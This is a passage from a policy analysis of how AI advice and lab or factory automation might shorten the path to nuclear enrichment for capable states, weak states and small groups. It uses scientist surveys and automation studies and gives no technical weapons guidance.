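Scientists' experience with AI gives some idea of what happens when thinking gets faster but physical testing doesn't. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

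In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter of all respondents named physical experiments or data collection as the main constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

These are scientists' own impressions. The survey may include too many frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels, according to Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A growing backlog also doesn't mean that testing has slowed. A laboratory with a hundred ideas and time to test five may learn more than one with five ideas, if it can choose well. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not measured the quality of the untested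 ideas, though he suspected that many were worth pursuing. He thought AI could help choose among them.

AI could help an enrichment programme most by improving its choices. When machines keep failing, as Iran's did, an AI model that ranked the right explanation near the top would save time on physical tests, even though it performed none itself. This is another reason why *s* can be larger than the share of time people spend at their desks.

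Checking AI's answers takes up some of the time they save. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking. If checking took exactly a quarter of the saving in the example where *s* is 0.4 and *k* is 10, the project would take 73% of its original time instead of 64%. Gamble adds that in physical fields, checking an answer often means running the experiment, which faster answers can't shorten.

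Records of how scientists use AI show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions, and scientists hardly used AI for most physical tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Both studies come from companies analysing their own products, but the companies have little reason to understate AI's uses.

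Anthropic's study also estimates that AI's present abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it 15 or 16 times. These are scenarios, not forecasts. In the simple formula, a 16-fold gain would require AI to take over about 94% of the work and do it instantly. That is plausible in fields where almost everything happens on a computer, but most of the work of building an enrichment plant is physical.

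A research laboratory is an imperfect guide to a weapons programme. Scientists often work on problems with no known answer, while a newcomer to enrichment is trying to repeat what others have done, and AI may be better at that. But the newcomer also has to build and run an industrial plant, so it probably spends more of its time on physical work than most of the scientists surveyed do.

### If machines also did the physical work

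So far the calculation has treated physical work as fixed, but robots could change that, and AI might help to design and control them. *Who's working on it*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls this "closing the loop". It argues that one of the most important differences between AI and human scientists will disappear once AI can suggest an experiment, observe the result and try again.

The size of the change depends on how much waiting remains. Suppose that expertise limits 40% of a project's time and physical work another 40%, while the last 20% is waiting for things like deliveries and for the plant to process its uranium:

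| What becomes ten times faster | Time left |
|---|---|
| Expertise only | 64% |
| Physical work only | 64% |
| Both | 28% |

Automating physical work has the same effect here as raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.8. People who expect AI to lower the barrier only a little often assume, without saying so, that robots won't improve much.

The most developed estimates of such gains come from biomedical research. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published evidence in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* and concluded that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast, and that future systems might make mental tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. Eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI could greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments.

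The largest speedups in the review came from work done entirely on a computer. The developers of one AI system reported that it completed whole computational studies in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. Some single laboratory tasks also sped up greatly. For example, an automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about forty times faster than the expected human pace. Whole projects that included laboratory work gained much less. In a protein engineering project, AI and automation cut the time from 6–12 months to six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought the same work could take one or two weeks if it ran without interruption. Most of the six months therefore went on waiting and coordination, and better models or faster robots alone would not remove those delays.

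Today's automated laboratories are also expensive, and James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that researchers can hire outside firms for particular stages of their work. But a secret weapons programme would reveal something about itself to each firm it hired. The paper also predicts that experts with practical laboratory knowledge will remain useful for a while, because they can discard bad proposals before anyone tests them.

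An enrichment programme would need much more than an automated laboratory, because a plant has to keep a large number of machines working together for years, while a laboratory repeats small tests and discards most of the samples. It would need automated factories and maintenance robots that can cope with unfamiliar faults. If such machines became common, they would also weaken the organisational part of the barrier, because a government could buy machines to do some of the work of the skilled workforce that Libya never had.

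Robots would also affect detection. A plant with fewer workers has fewer people who might defect or talk to outsiders, and such people helped expose the secret programmes in Iraq and Iran. But the plant would still need uranium, electricity and a site, and it would still give off heat. The robots' makers could also refuse to sell or service them, at least while few companies made them. That control would weaken once every industrial country produced robots, as it did with the machine tools needed for centrifuges.

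Automation at this level would change much more than better advice would, because it would reduce the labour and skill needed to make fissile material as well as the time needed to plan the work. A weapon would still require the material, but more governments could afford to produce it.

### A capable state, a weak state and a small group

AI and automation would not help every would-be proliferator equally, because different things hold them back:

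| | Capable state | Weak state | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle now | its own choice and other states' reactions | organisation, industry and skilled people | no fissile material and no way to make it |
| Effect of AI expertise | saves some time | could save years if the organisation works | helps mainly if the group already has material |
| Effect of automated factories | faster and larger production | could replace some missing industry | small, since it still lacks uranium and a secure site |

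A capable state such as Japan already has engineers, a nuclear industry and money. Gaining expertise would probably take up only a small share of the time it needed to build a bomb, so AI would save it less time than it would save a newcomer. But if other governments believed that AI had shortened the time between a decision and a bomb, they would be less confident of responding in time, and a rival might start its own programme as a precaution, even if the belief were wrong.

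Weak states differ too much for a single forecast to be reliable. In those with a working administration, AI could do much of the design, planning and training that the state would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. It could also keep track of thousands of tasks and suppliers, which would provide some of the management ability that Kemp considers the remaining hurdle.

A state like Libya in the 1980s, without steady electricity or working institutions, would gain much less. Its leader might also distrust a system that gave his engineers more independence. Automated factories would help such a state more than advice, since they could replace some of the people it lacks. But the state would have to keep the factories supplied and repaired.

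The formula for time hardly applies to a small group without fissile material. If the group cannot complete one step, it will never finish, however much it speeds up the others. Enrichment would remain a step it could not complete, even with an excellent AI adviser.

The calculation is different if the material is stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in 1,000 chance of getting enough HEU and then a 10% chance of making a working device, for an overall chance of one in 10,000. If AI raised the second figure to 50%, the overall chance would be one in 2,000, which is five times as high but still small. The case for guarding the material would become stronger, because halving the chance of theft would prevent five times as many attacks as it would without AI.
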